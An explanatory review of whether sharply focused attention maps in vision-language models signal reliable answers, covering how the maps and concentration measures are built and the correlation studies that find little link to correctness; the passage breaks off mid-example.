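# Do Focused Attention Maps in Vision-Language Models Mean Reliable Answers?

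## Attention maps and the belief that a focused map means a reliable answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer "Yes" or "No" when asked "Is there a dog?" about a photograph, or write a caption when asked for a description. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its correct ones, so users want a sign of which answers to trust. One popular sign is the attention map, a heatmap over the image that shows how much weight the model gave each part while producing an answer. Many people consider the "Yes" well founded if the bright area is tightly focused on the dog, and suspect a guess if it spreads over the background.

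*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) named this belief the attention-confidence assumption. Both describe the Reliability Probe study, which tested the assumption on three openly available VLMs with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and report almost no correlation between how focused a map was and whether the answer was right. Other researchers have obtained results more favourable to attention, sometimes by measuring a different property of the attention weights.

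### From image to answer

A typical VLM consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares, called image patches, and summarises the content of each patch as a vector (a list of numbers). The connector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the tokens of the question, and the model then writes its answer one token at a time.

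LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the three models in the Reliability Probe study, combines the CLIP encoder, a small two-layer connector and the Vicuna language model. It represents an image as 576 tokens in a 24-by-24 grid. PaliGemma-3B has the same design but uses different components. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the number of image tokens varies with the image's resolution.

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same internal design (32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 18 in PaliGemma-3B, 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B). In each layer an attention step moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer then processes every token separately. For the attention step, the layer computes a query vector q for the token that is to receive information and a key vector k_j for every token j that can supply it. The attention weight on token j is

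α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all tokens that can supply information. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The layer multiplies a further vector from each token, its value vector, by that token's weight and adds up the results. An attention weight is therefore a mixing proportion: it fixes how large a share token j has in the blend that the receiving token gets. Each layer makes several such blends side by side, in units called heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads per layer, so for every token of its answer there are 1,024 separate sets of weights.

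### From weights to heatmap

Nobody looks at all 1,024 heatmaps for each word, so whoever draws a map has to choose a layer and an output token, and usually averages over the heads. Mann and colleagues averaged over all heads and all answer tokens, which left one map per layer, and then rescaled the weights on the image patches to sum to 1.

Suppose that, after averaging, an answer token puts weights of 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02 on an image's four patches and 0.80 on the text. Rescaling divides each patch weight by their sum, 0.20, and the map becomes 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The map would be the same if the patches had received 0.40 in total in the same proportions, so rescaling hides how much weight the image received. Averaging also loses information. If one head puts all its weight on the first patch and another puts all its weight on the last, the average has two bright spots, even though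 each head focused on only one patch.

Papers often call these weights "cross-attention", which can be misleading. Some architectures do have a separate cross-attention module, in which text tokens attend to the image. LLaVA-type models instead put image and text tokens in one sequence and apply self-attention to all of them, so "cross-attention" in papers about these models means the part of self-attention that runs from text tokens to image tokens. Mann and colleagues accordingly take their weights from the language model's ordinary attention modules. The companion paper is less consistent, since its overview diagram places the maps in the visual encoder, while its appendix takes them from the 32 layers of Vicuna. The difference matters because the encoder also has attention weights, between image patches, and computes them without the question as input.

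### What the assumption claims

The attention-confidence assumption is that an answer deserves more trust when the model's visual attention is concentrated on the region relevant to the question, and less when it is scattered. Two weaker claims often accompany this assumption.

There is little doubt that attention takes part in the computation, since it carries information from the image tokens to the answer tokens. The further claim that an attention map shows what the model "looked at", meaning that the bright patches supplied the information behind the answer, is open to dispute. Even if that were true of every map, a focused map would not imply a reliable answer. A person can look straight at a clock and misread the time, and a model could likewise draw its information from the right patches and still produce the wrong word. It could also answer correctly from the general character of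 a scene, without any narrow focus.

The assumption compares answers, since it holds that correct ones should come with tighter maps than incorrect ones, while the two weaker claims concern only a single answer and what went into it. A model that focused sharply on every question, including those it got wrong, would satisfy both weaker claims, but its maps would not help anyone identify the wrong answers. Mann and colleagues likewise call the assumption strictly stronger than the claim of causal involvement, because it requires the structure of attention to track the model's probability of being right.

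### Shape, location and amount

"Focused on the relevant region" runs together two properties of a map, and a third disappears when the weights are rescaled.

The shape of attention is how concentrated the map is, and its location is whether the weight falls on the part of the image that matters for the question. If the toy map's values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 swap places among the patches, the shape, measured by the spread of the weights, stays the same, but the location can change completely. The amount of attention is the share that goes to the image as a whole, which was 0.20 in the original example and 0.40 in the variant that gave the identical heatmap.

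These properties require different data. Researchers can compute shape from the attention weights alone, so it is easy to study across thousands of questions. To measure location, they also need to know which region is relevant, which normally takes human annotators. To measure amount, they need the weights before rescaling, so they cannot recover it from a finished heatmap.

They also correspond to different errors. A model that would answer "yellow" to a question about a banana whatever the picture shows might give the image little attention overall, but concentrate that attention in a neat spot on the fruit. A model that confuses two neighbouring objects might have a tight map in the wrong place. The assumption as worded concerns both shape and location, but the two main measures in the Reliability Probe study, spatial entropy and cluster count, capture only shape. A null result for shape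 is evidence against trusting a map because it looks sharp, but it does not settle whether attention to the right place, or to the image at all, goes with correct answers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

A similar belief appeared earlier in research on text models, where heatmaps over words were a common way to explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their models were mostly recurrent networks that read a text in both directions before an attention layer weighs the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and a different set of weights should produce a different prediction.

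Neither expectation was well supported. They compared importance measures using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree fully and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between attention and a gradient measure (how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word), τ averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of a newsgroup dataset. To test the second expectation, they shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 in classification. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell on the word "waste", but weights that fell on "was" instead gave the same prediction. Their most relevant test for focused maps examined peaked attention, where one word takes most of the weight. Such weights were only slightly harder to replace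 without changing the output than spread-out ones. The main exception was the recognition of diabetes in medical records, where a few telltale words determine the prediction and altering the attention did change the output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the inputs of the attention layer itself by importance. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, but with their main architecture, between 84% and 90% of test documents in each of four datasets kept their predicted label under either removal. They also removed items one after another until the label changed. In ten of the 16 models whose inputs had passed through an encoder, removing items in order of gradient changed the label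 in fewer steps than removing them in order of attention for more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations with other importance measures and attacked the replacement experiment. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights of a finished model, separately for each text, and so had cut them loose from the components that compute them. With that much freedom it is no surprise to find alternatives, and their existence does not show that any trainable model would attend in that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests instead:

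- They replaced learned attention with equal weights. On two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, barely moved (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them). Where a model does not need attention, they argued, the debate has no object.
- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much its attention varies anyway.
- They gave the learned weights to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
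- They trained a whole adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions with attention as different as possible.

On film reviews, the adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.905, although its attention was nearly as far from the original's as the distance measure allows. But when the simple model used the adversary's weights, its F1 fell to 0.700. The simple model also did worse with the adversary's weights on two of the other three datasets, while on the fourth, about anaemia, they worked as well as the original's. So learned attention carries information about which words matter, even though other weights can yield the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may offer one explanation among several, and that much depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one, which describes what actually produced the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc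 Interpretability* (2024) later surveyed the debate, including the argument that whether attention counts as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

Part of the original criticism also applies to images. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention agreed much better with gradients when the model did not mix words before weighing them (τ of about 0.65 on film reviews, against 0.37 when it did). They suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the difference, since a weight assigned to one word then applies to a vector that also carries traces of many others. A VLM's image encoder mixes patches in a comparable way before the language model assigns any weight, so the information behind a bright square on a heatmap may have come from other parts of the image.

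This debate doesn't provide evidence about reliability, because it didn't consider whether the model's answers were correct. Serrano and Smith say explicitly that a model can give a wrong output and still count as interpretable, provided the account of the factors behind it is faithful. So even if attention did explain a model's outputs, a focused map could accompany a wrong answer. Attention might also be a poor explanation but still help predict errors. Testing the attention-confidence assumption requires comparing attention when the model succeeds and when it fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this on one narrow task without images, in which text models are told not to use a certain word. Among the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, while the words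 "Do not" received 0.006 both times.

### What heatmaps do to people's trust

The most relevant controlled evidence on how readers respond to heatmaps, as distinct from what the maps contain, comes from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021). Its 19 online studies had 950 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Several of the studies used GradCAM, a method that marks the image regions that contributed to an image classifier's prediction.

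In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its heatmap and judged whether the prediction was correct. For photographs of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, compared with 70.8% and 55.2% for everyday objects from the ImageNet collection. In another task, they saw four candidate predictions for the same image, each with a heatmap but no class name, and had to pick the correct one. For birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right and 26.4% when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet on those same failures they could identify the option the classifier had chosen 53.6% of the time, so the heatmaps revealed something about what the classifier had predicted but almost nothing about whether the prediction was correct.

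Kim and colleagues found near-zero correlation between participants' confidence and how well the heatmap was localised on the object, which suggests that participants did not trust tidy maps more than messy ones. When participants saw the true class names in the ImageNet version of the four-way task, their accuracy on correctly classified images fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the names may have led people to favour well-placed heatmaps, but a two-point drop is weak evidence for this.

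The study is of limited use here because it had no group without heatmaps. With class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to go on. The results therefore show that people given a heatmap accept many wrong predictions, but not that the heatmap raised their trust. The study also used GradCAM maps from a classifier, not attention maps from a VLM. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which vary a good deal from person to person. That criticism mainly concerns explanations by example patches and hardly applies to the four-way choice, where participants just pick an option.

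### Correlation with a yes/no label, and AUROC

To test the assumption on a model, a researcher scores how focused each answer's attention map is, marks the answer as correct or incorrect, and checks whether answers with more focused maps are correct more often. Most studies report one of two statistics.

The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one variable is a number and the other a yes/no label. With the label coded as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, it equals

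r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)),

where M₁ and M₀ are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, s is the standard deviation of all scores, and p is the share of correct answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two averages coincide.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

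In an invented example, three correct answers have focus scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The averages are 0.63 for correct answers and 0.50 for incorrect ones, the standard deviation of all five scores is 0.21, and the correlation r between focus and correctness is about 0.31. The correct answer has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Someone who chose the higher-scoring answer in each pair would pick the wrong one a third of the time.

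The expected sign of the correlation between an attention score and correctness depends on what the score measures. Spatial entropy and cluster count are both low when attention is concentrated, so if focused maps mean reliable answers, both should correlate negatively with correctness.

Both statistics can also miss a pattern in which accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with the score. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.1 and two incorrect ones both score 0.5, then r is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, although accepting only answers with extreme scores would sort all four correctly. Similarly, if a tight map is a good sign for one type of question and a bad sign for another, the two effects can cancel when the questions are pooled.

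## How the concentration of an attention map is measured

The Reliability Probe study uses two measures of shape, spatial entropy and cluster count. A third, component entropy, comes from research on locating objects in images. The three can give conflicting results for the same map, so a finding based on one does not necessarily hold for the others.

### Spatial entropy

Mann and colleagues compute spatial entropy from the averaged and rescaled map of each layer. If m_s is the weight of image patch s, the spatial entropy is

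H_s = −Σ_s m_s log m_s.

H_s is 0 when one patch holds all the weight and highest when all patches hold the same weight. With natural logarithms, the maximum for the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5-7B is ln 576, or 6.36.

These values are easier to interpret as a number of patches. If k patches share the weight equally and the others have none, H_s equals ln k, so exp(H_s) equals k. For an uneven map, exp(H_s) is the effective number of patches, meaning the number of equally weighted patches that would have the same entropy. An H_s of 6.36 corresponds to 576 effective patches and an H_s of 3 to about 20. Each drop of 0.69 in H_s halves the effective number, so a change from 576 to 288 counts the same as a change from 2 to 1 in a correlation based on H_s.

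The maximum H_s depends on the number of patches in the grid. A perfectly even map has an H_s of 6.36 on 576 patches and 6.93 on 1,024. This affects comparisons between models with different grids, and also between answers from Qwen2-VL-7B, because its number of image tokens varies with the image's resolution. Dividing H_s by the logarithm of the number of patches would remove the effect. Mann and colleagues' formula does not do this, so some of the variation in H_s between Qwen2-VL's answers may reflect image size.

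Mann and colleagues also track how the entropy changes from one layer to the next, ΔH_s = H_s(l) − H_s(l−1), where l is the layer. A negative value means attention has become more concentrated. For example, if H_s falls from 5.0 to 4.3, ΔH_s is −0.7 and the effective number of patches drops from 148 to 74. They use ΔH_s to describe models that focus early and spread their attention again in later layers.

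### Cluster count

Shuffling the patches does not change H_s, so nine bright patches have the same entropy whether they form a compact square or are scattered across the image. A person looking at the heatmaps would call only the square focused.

The cluster count C_k is meant to capture this difference. Mann and colleagues keep only the brightest patches, which make up the top 30% of attention mass, and count the connected areas they form on the grid. Two patches belong to the same area if they share an edge or if a chain of edge-sharing patches links them (four-neighbour adjacency). C_k is the number of areas minus one, so a map with a single focus has a C_k of 0.

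Under this rule, patches that touch only at their corners are separate. A thin diagonal object, such as a taut dog lead covering five patches, would count as five areas and have a C_k of 4. As a check, Mann and colleagues repeated their attention analyses using DBSCAN with a neighbourhood radius of 1.5 and a minimum of three points. This clustering algorithm groups nearby points and discards isolated ones as noise. If the radius is in patch widths, diagonal neighbours (1.41 apart) count as close, and the dog lead becomes one cluster. The correlations with correctness changed by no more than 0.01, so the rule for joining patches made little difference.

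The 30% threshold also makes C_k 0 whenever one patch holds 30% of the weight, even if the rest is scattered across the image. A C_k of 0 is not always desirable either, because some questions call for attention in more than one place, such as how many dogs are in a picture or whether a cup stands to the left of a plate.

### Component entropy

Component entropy combines the two ideas by measuring entropy over connected areas instead of single patches. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find attention heads that follow objects, and calls it spatial entropy. Mann and colleagues use the same name for H_s, but the two measures can give very different values for the same map.

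The calculation subtracts the map's mean weight from every patch and keeps only patches with a positive remainder. Remaining patches that touch, even diagonally, belong to the same connected area. If p_i is the share of area i, the component entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, which is 0 for a single area and ln N for N areas with equal shares.

The shares can be calculated in two ways. Kang and colleagues use size, so an area of six patches counts twice as much as an area of three, however bright either is. They took the measure from *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2022), which instead adds up the amounts by which the patches of an area exceed the mean. Kang and colleagues' formula can give values above 1, although they state that their measure runs from 0 to 1. For example, four areas of equal size give ln 4, or about 1.39.

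Peruzzo and colleagues instead trained image classifiers with an extra penalty on attention maps that break up into many small blobs, assuming that an object usually fills one or a few connected regions. In a model that already had a small change to its last layer, the penalty raised accuracy on a 100-class dataset from 75.7% to 76.7%. This suggests that training a classifier to produce compact attention maps can be useful, but it doesn't show whether an individual compact map comes with a correct prediction. A single area is also not ideal for every image. In their illustration, a bear stands half hidden behind a tree beside a river, and the map has four large areas, two on the bear and two on its reflection.

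### The measures on one small grid

Suppose two attention maps on a 4-by-4 grid each put weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four patches and none on the other twelve. In the first map the four patches form a 2-by-2 block, and in the second they are in the four corners. A third map spreads the weight evenly over the top half of the image, with 0.125 on each of eight patches.

| Measure | 2-by-2 block | Four corners | Even top half |
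|---|---|---|---|
| H_s | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.08 |
| Effective number of patches, exp(H_s) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8 |
| C_k at 30% of mass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C_k at 90% of mass | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Component entropy, shares by size | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Component entropy, shares by weight above the mean | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

The block and the corners have the same four weights, so their H_s is the same, at 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. Their C_k is also the same at the 30% threshold, because the brightest patch holds 40% of the weight and is the only one left. At 90%, three patches remain. They touch in the block but form three separate areas in the corners, which gives the corners a C_k of 2. In the even map, all eight patches tie, so they stay together as one area at either threshold.

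For component entropy, the mean weight is 1/16, or 0.0625, and all four bright patches exceed it. When the patches are in the corners, each forms a separate area. If the shares are calculated by size, each area has a quarter and the entropy is 1.39. If they are calculated by weight above the mean, the shares are 0.45, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.05, and the entropy is 1.18.

H_s thus does not distinguish the block from the corners, and component entropy does not distinguish the block from half the image. C_k at 30% is 0 for all three maps, so it distinguishes none of them. Real maps have hundreds of patches, and C_k discriminates better when many of them are needed to reach 30% of the weight. But a single patch with very high weight causes the same problem on a grid of any size. A test with H_s and C_k therefore covers two rather specific meanings of "focused".

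### Localisation heads

Kang and colleagues studied whether a VLM's attention shows which object a phrase refers to. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention averaged over heads and layers looked sparse and noisy, but some individual heads consistently highlighted the right object across different images. Kang and colleagues call these localisation heads.

To find these heads, the researchers gave the model 1,000 image-phrase pairs from RefCOCO, a dataset in which each phrase picks out one object in a photograph. They used the attention from the last token of the phrase, since that token can draw on everything before it. For each head they computed the attention sum, which is the total weight on the image tokens, and discarded heads with a low average. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the cut-off was 0.24, and most heads fell below it. For each pair, they then recorded the ten remaining heads with the lowest component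 entropy, and they counted how often each head was among the ten. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 appeared most often, followed by head 13 of the same layer.

This selection uses amount and shape but no information about where the object is. Kang and colleagues then compared each head's map with the annotated outline of the object. Heads that made the list more often overlapped more with the outlines, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model they examined. When they summed the maps of the top three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B and drew a box around the bright area, the box matched the annotated one in 87.2% of validation cases. (A match means that the area common to both boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.)

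A low component entropy, then, can help to identify heads that attend to the right place. But it did so only in combination with the other steps, as these results for LLaVA-1.5-13B show:

| How the three heads were chosen | Boxes that matched |
|---|---|
| Highest attention sum only, same heads for all images | 23.9% |
| Lowest component entropy only, same heads for all images | 31.3% |
| Both criteria, new choice for each image | 67.4% |
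| Both criteria, same heads for all images | 87.2% |

The gap between the last two rows is the most relevant for people who read heatmaps. Kang and colleagues explain it by the fact that a map can have a clear cluster in one image that is unrelated to the text. A head whose maps are compact across hundreds of images is more likely to attend to what the text describes. A user with only one answer and one heatmap cannot check for that consistency.

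A model can also locate an object internally without stating its location correctly in its output. On RefCOCOg, a related dataset with longer phrases, boxes drawn from LLaVA-1.5-7B's localisation heads were correct in 82.3% of cases, but boxes the model had to produce itself were correct in only 2.9%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to describe objects rather than state their coordinates, and that these heads may only indirectly support the text it normally generates.

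### Sharp maps without relevant content

Scaling up the attention scores can make a map sharper without changing the ranking of the patches. Attention weights come from exponentials of the scores q·k_j / √d, so if the query vector q doubles in length, the ratio between any two weights is squared. The four weights in the small example would become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the effective number of patches would fall from 3.6 to 2.9. Peruzzo and colleagues ran into this problem during training. When they computed their penalty from the final weights, the network could reduce it by producing maps with a single bright patch, so they used the scores before the exponential. They also cite earlier findings that the same type of image encoder can have tidy or scattered maps depending on how it was trained. Differences in sharpness between two models may therefore have little to do with which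 one is more reliable.

A more common worry is the attention sink, a token that draws large weight without carrying content relevant to the question. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to transfer still has to put its weight somewhere. According to the review of this research in *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026), Kang's group showed in *See What You Are Told* (2025) that certain image tokens consistently receive high attention because of their own properties, whatever text the model is generating. The group linked this to very large values in a few dimensions of the tokens' hidden states. Darcet and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), had described a similar phenomenon, in which a large part of visual attention goes to a few outlier tokens with unusually long vectors.

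Such tokens may still have a function. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings of Darcet's group as showing that transformers may use several tokens as registers to collect information about the whole image. A bright square over a patch of empty sky could then mean that the model is retrieving a summary of the scene from that token. The attention would help the model answer, but the heatmap would mislead anyone who takes it to mean that the sky matters.

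Sinks can strongly affect the measures. Suppose that one of 576 patches is a sink with 30% of the image attention and that the rest is spread evenly. H_s falls from 6.36 to 5.06, and the effective number of patches falls from 576 to 157. C_k and the component entropy are both 0, their most focused value, because only the sink exceeds the mean, even though the rest of the map has no focus at all. If the sink's strength also varies from image to image for reasons unrelated to correctness, it adds noise to H_s and weakens any correlation between H_s and correctness.

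### The border bias

Bright patches that are irrelevant to the question also tend to lie in particular places. Berger and colleagues ran four recent VLMs on 1,800 image-question pairs and recorded the attention to each patch in every layer and head. They then divided the share of image attention that a group of patches received by the group's share of all patches. They call this ratio enrichment, and a value of 1 means that the group received as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly.

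| | Outermost ring of patches | All other patches | Most enriched patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left corner |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left corner |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right corner |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right corner |
| Regions marked by people | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, away from the border |

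All four models attended disproportionately to the border, but the regions that human annotators marked as important for the answer were mostly towards the centre. Berger and colleagues conclude that the most attended patch usually falls outside the relevant region.

On a 24-by-24 grid, the outermost ring contains 92 of 576 patches, or 16%. An enrichment of 1.50 would raise its share of the attention to 24%, and a corner patch with an enrichment of 7.79 would receive 1.4%. Even with this bias, most of the attention goes to the interior. The enrichments are averages over all layers, heads and questions, so individual maps can be more extreme. None of the three models in the Reliability Probe study is among the four tested. For LLaVA, Berger and colleagues cite earlier reports of a different bias, towards the lower part of the image.

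### Averaging over heads

Averaging over heads can make the problem of sinks worse, because it preserves the attention that heads share and dilutes the rest. Suppose each of the 32 heads in a layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B puts half of its image attention on the same corner patch and the other half on a patch that no other head attends to. In the average, the corner patch has a weight of 0.5 and each of the other 32 patches has about 0.016, so the heatmap shows one bright corner. If the question is about a dog and one of the faint patches contains it, that patch has the same weight as the other 31.

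H_s for this average is 2.43, which corresponds to 11 effective patches, even though each head attends to only two. The entropy of an average map is never lower than the average entropy of the individual maps, when each head is weighted by the attention it gives the image. A high H_s can therefore mean either that each head is scattered or that each head is focused on a different spot. Averaging over answer tokens has the same effect. This hardly matters for a "Yes" or "No" answer, but it can matter for a long description, where the words "dog" and "bicycle" may each have a compact map of their own.

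Experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that extra heads can quickly blur a useful signal. When they combined the maps of each model's top localisation heads to outline objects, the average score over ten models rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 65.4 with four and 58.9 with five. All five heads were among the best in their model, whereas a standard heatmap averages over every head.

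### Relative attention

One remedy is to compare the attention for a question with the attention the same image receives under a neutral prompt. Zhang and colleagues take the weights from the first answer position to the image, average them over heads, and repeat the calculation with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They then divide the first map by the second, patch by patch:

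A_rel(x, q) = A(x, q) / A(x, q′),

where x is the image, q the question and q′ the general instruction. In models whose connector mixes patches before passing them to the language model, they first use the connector's own attention weights to trace each image token back to the patches it came from. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need this step, because each of its image tokens corresponds to one patch.

Suppose an attention sink in the corner has a weight of 0.30 under both prompts. The patch with a dog's collar has a weight of 0.020 when the question is about the collar and 0.004 under the general instruction. On the ordinary map, the corner is 15 times as bright as the collar. After the division, the corner has a value of 1 and the collar a value of 5. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a test of how VLMs cope with misleading images, uses the same quotient in its case studies, with the stated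 purpose of removing the model's default visual bias.

Dividing the weights in this way has two weaknesses. A patch whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 also gets a value of 5, so a tiny fluctuation in a patch that contributes almost nothing can look as important as the collar. The general instruction is also not neutral, since describing a dog photograph presumably draws attention to the dog too. If the question is about the whole dog, dividing by that attention removes some of what the map should show. The method is better suited to small details that a general description would skip, which is what Zhang and colleagues studied.

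Relative attention also depends on both where attention falls and how much the patches receive in total. If a question doubles the attention to every patch, every quotient doubles, although the pattern is the same. The quotients do not sum to 1, so anyone computing H_s from them has to rescale them first. The result then describes how concentrated the change in attention is, not the attention itself.

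Mann and colleagues define H_s and C_k on the uncorrected attention weights, so any sinks and border patches count towards both. If neither measure correlates with correctness, the shape of question-related attention may be unrelated to reliability, or attention unrelated to the question may be hiding a relationship between them.

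## Correlation studies: does the shape of the map predict a correct answer?

In the Reliability Probe study, Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between correctness and either spatial entropy (H_s) or cluster count (C_k). This is strong evidence against using either measure as a general sign of a reliable answer in the three models they tested. It is weaker evidence about particular types of question, because they published no separate correlation for two thirds of the items.

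### The questions

The pool of 3,090 items came from three sources:

- 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, a test of object hallucination.
- 90 open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench.
- 2,000 questions that Mann and colleagues wrote about everyday photographs, half on counting and half on spatial relations. They checked the correct answers by hand.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a benchmark in which every question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?" *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the benchmark as using 500 images from each of three datasets and asking about three present and three absent objects per image. A model that always answers "Yes" therefore scores 50%, as MultiModal-GPT did in the original evaluation.

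Mann and colleagues used the adversarial version, which picks absent objects that often appear with the objects in the image. For example, if a photograph shows a laid table without a fork, a likely question is "Is there a fork in the image?" A model that relies on which objects usually appear together will tend to answer "Yes".

The assumption that a focused map means a reliable answer makes its clearest prediction for questions about one object that is present in the image. If the 1,000 POPE items kept the benchmark's balance, only about 500 of the 3,090 items were of this kind. For most of the pool, a single tight focus may not be ideal, because counting and spatial questions often involve several places and questions about absent objects have no relevant region.

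### The pooled correlations

Under the assumption, both correlations should be negative.

| Measure | Correlation with correctness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| C_k | 0.001 | −0.034 to 0.036 |
| H_s | −0.012 | −0.047 to 0.024 |

The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a useful linear relationship across the whole pool. Even at a correlation of −0.047, the most favourable value in either interval, H_s would account for only 0.2% of the variation in correctness. If half the answers were correct and the scores were normally distributed, that correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.53.

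Mann and colleagues add that their conclusion holds after correcting for multiple comparisons. This adds little support, because such corrections make it harder to declare an effect and so cannot overturn a finding of no effect. The narrow intervals support the conclusion better.

It is less clear which models' answers the correlations describe. An interval of about ±0.035 is consistent with 3,090 answers in total. If all three models had answered every question, there would have been 9,270 answers and the interval would have been closer to ±0.02. Mann and colleagues do not state how many answers each model contributed. They also refer to more than 50,000 samples in their ICLR abstract, but they give 3,090 for the same correlation in both full papers.

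### Results for each model

The separate results for the three models are also close to chance, with one possible exception.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of H_s and C_k on POPE | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Best R² from selected attention heads | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| Correlation equivalent to that R² | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy of a classifier with 11 attention features | 53% | 55% | 52% |

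The POPE figures are given to three decimals, but sampling error makes them less precise than that. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of the POPE questions correctly, so it made about 126 errors in 1,000 answers. With so few errors, the AUROC could be off by about 0.05 in either direction. A weak signal is therefore possible, but not one that would help a user much.

For the second row, Mann and colleagues selected the attention heads that contributed most directly to the output and combined several features of their attention. R² is the share of the variation in correctness that these features explain. Mann and colleagues treat all three R² values as negligible, but PaliGemma's 0.080 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. In a balanced set with normally distributed scores, this would give an AUROC of about 0.66, which would be too low to rely on for a single answer but clearly better than guessing.

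The R² of 0.080 may be inflated, since it is the best of several results. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, which should let a classifier sort about 62% of a balanced set correctly, but the one for PaliGemma sorted 55% correctly. Mann and colleagues don't state whether they calculated R² on held-out data. The 0.080 may reflect overfitting, or it may show that averaging over all heads discards a modest signal.

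The classifier was meant to find patterns that a simple correlation misses. It combined XGBoost and a random forest, two methods that build many decision trees and pool their predictions. Its 11 features included entropy, fragmentation, peakedness and products of such features, and it was trained on answers marked as correct or incorrect. Decision trees can learn, for example, that very low and very high entropy both predict wrong answers, so the classifier's poor result is evidence against many non-linear patterns too.

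An accuracy of 52–55% is close to chance only if half of the answers were correct, which Mann and colleagues imply was the case. In an unbalanced set, it would be worse than always guessing the more common label. The classifier had no feature for question type, so it could not easily learn that focus helps with one type and not another. It also used only summaries of the maps. A larger network given LLaVA's full maps from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps contain some information about correctness that the summaries lose.

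### The dog's collar and the baseball players

Mann and colleagues illustrate the result with two wrong answers. In the first, PaliGemma was shown a photograph of a dog on a surfboard and asked, "Is the dog wearing a collar?" It answered "No", although the dog's red collar was clearly visible. The attention map was excellent by both measures, with an H_s of 0.321, among the lowest 15% in the dataset, and a C_k of 0.

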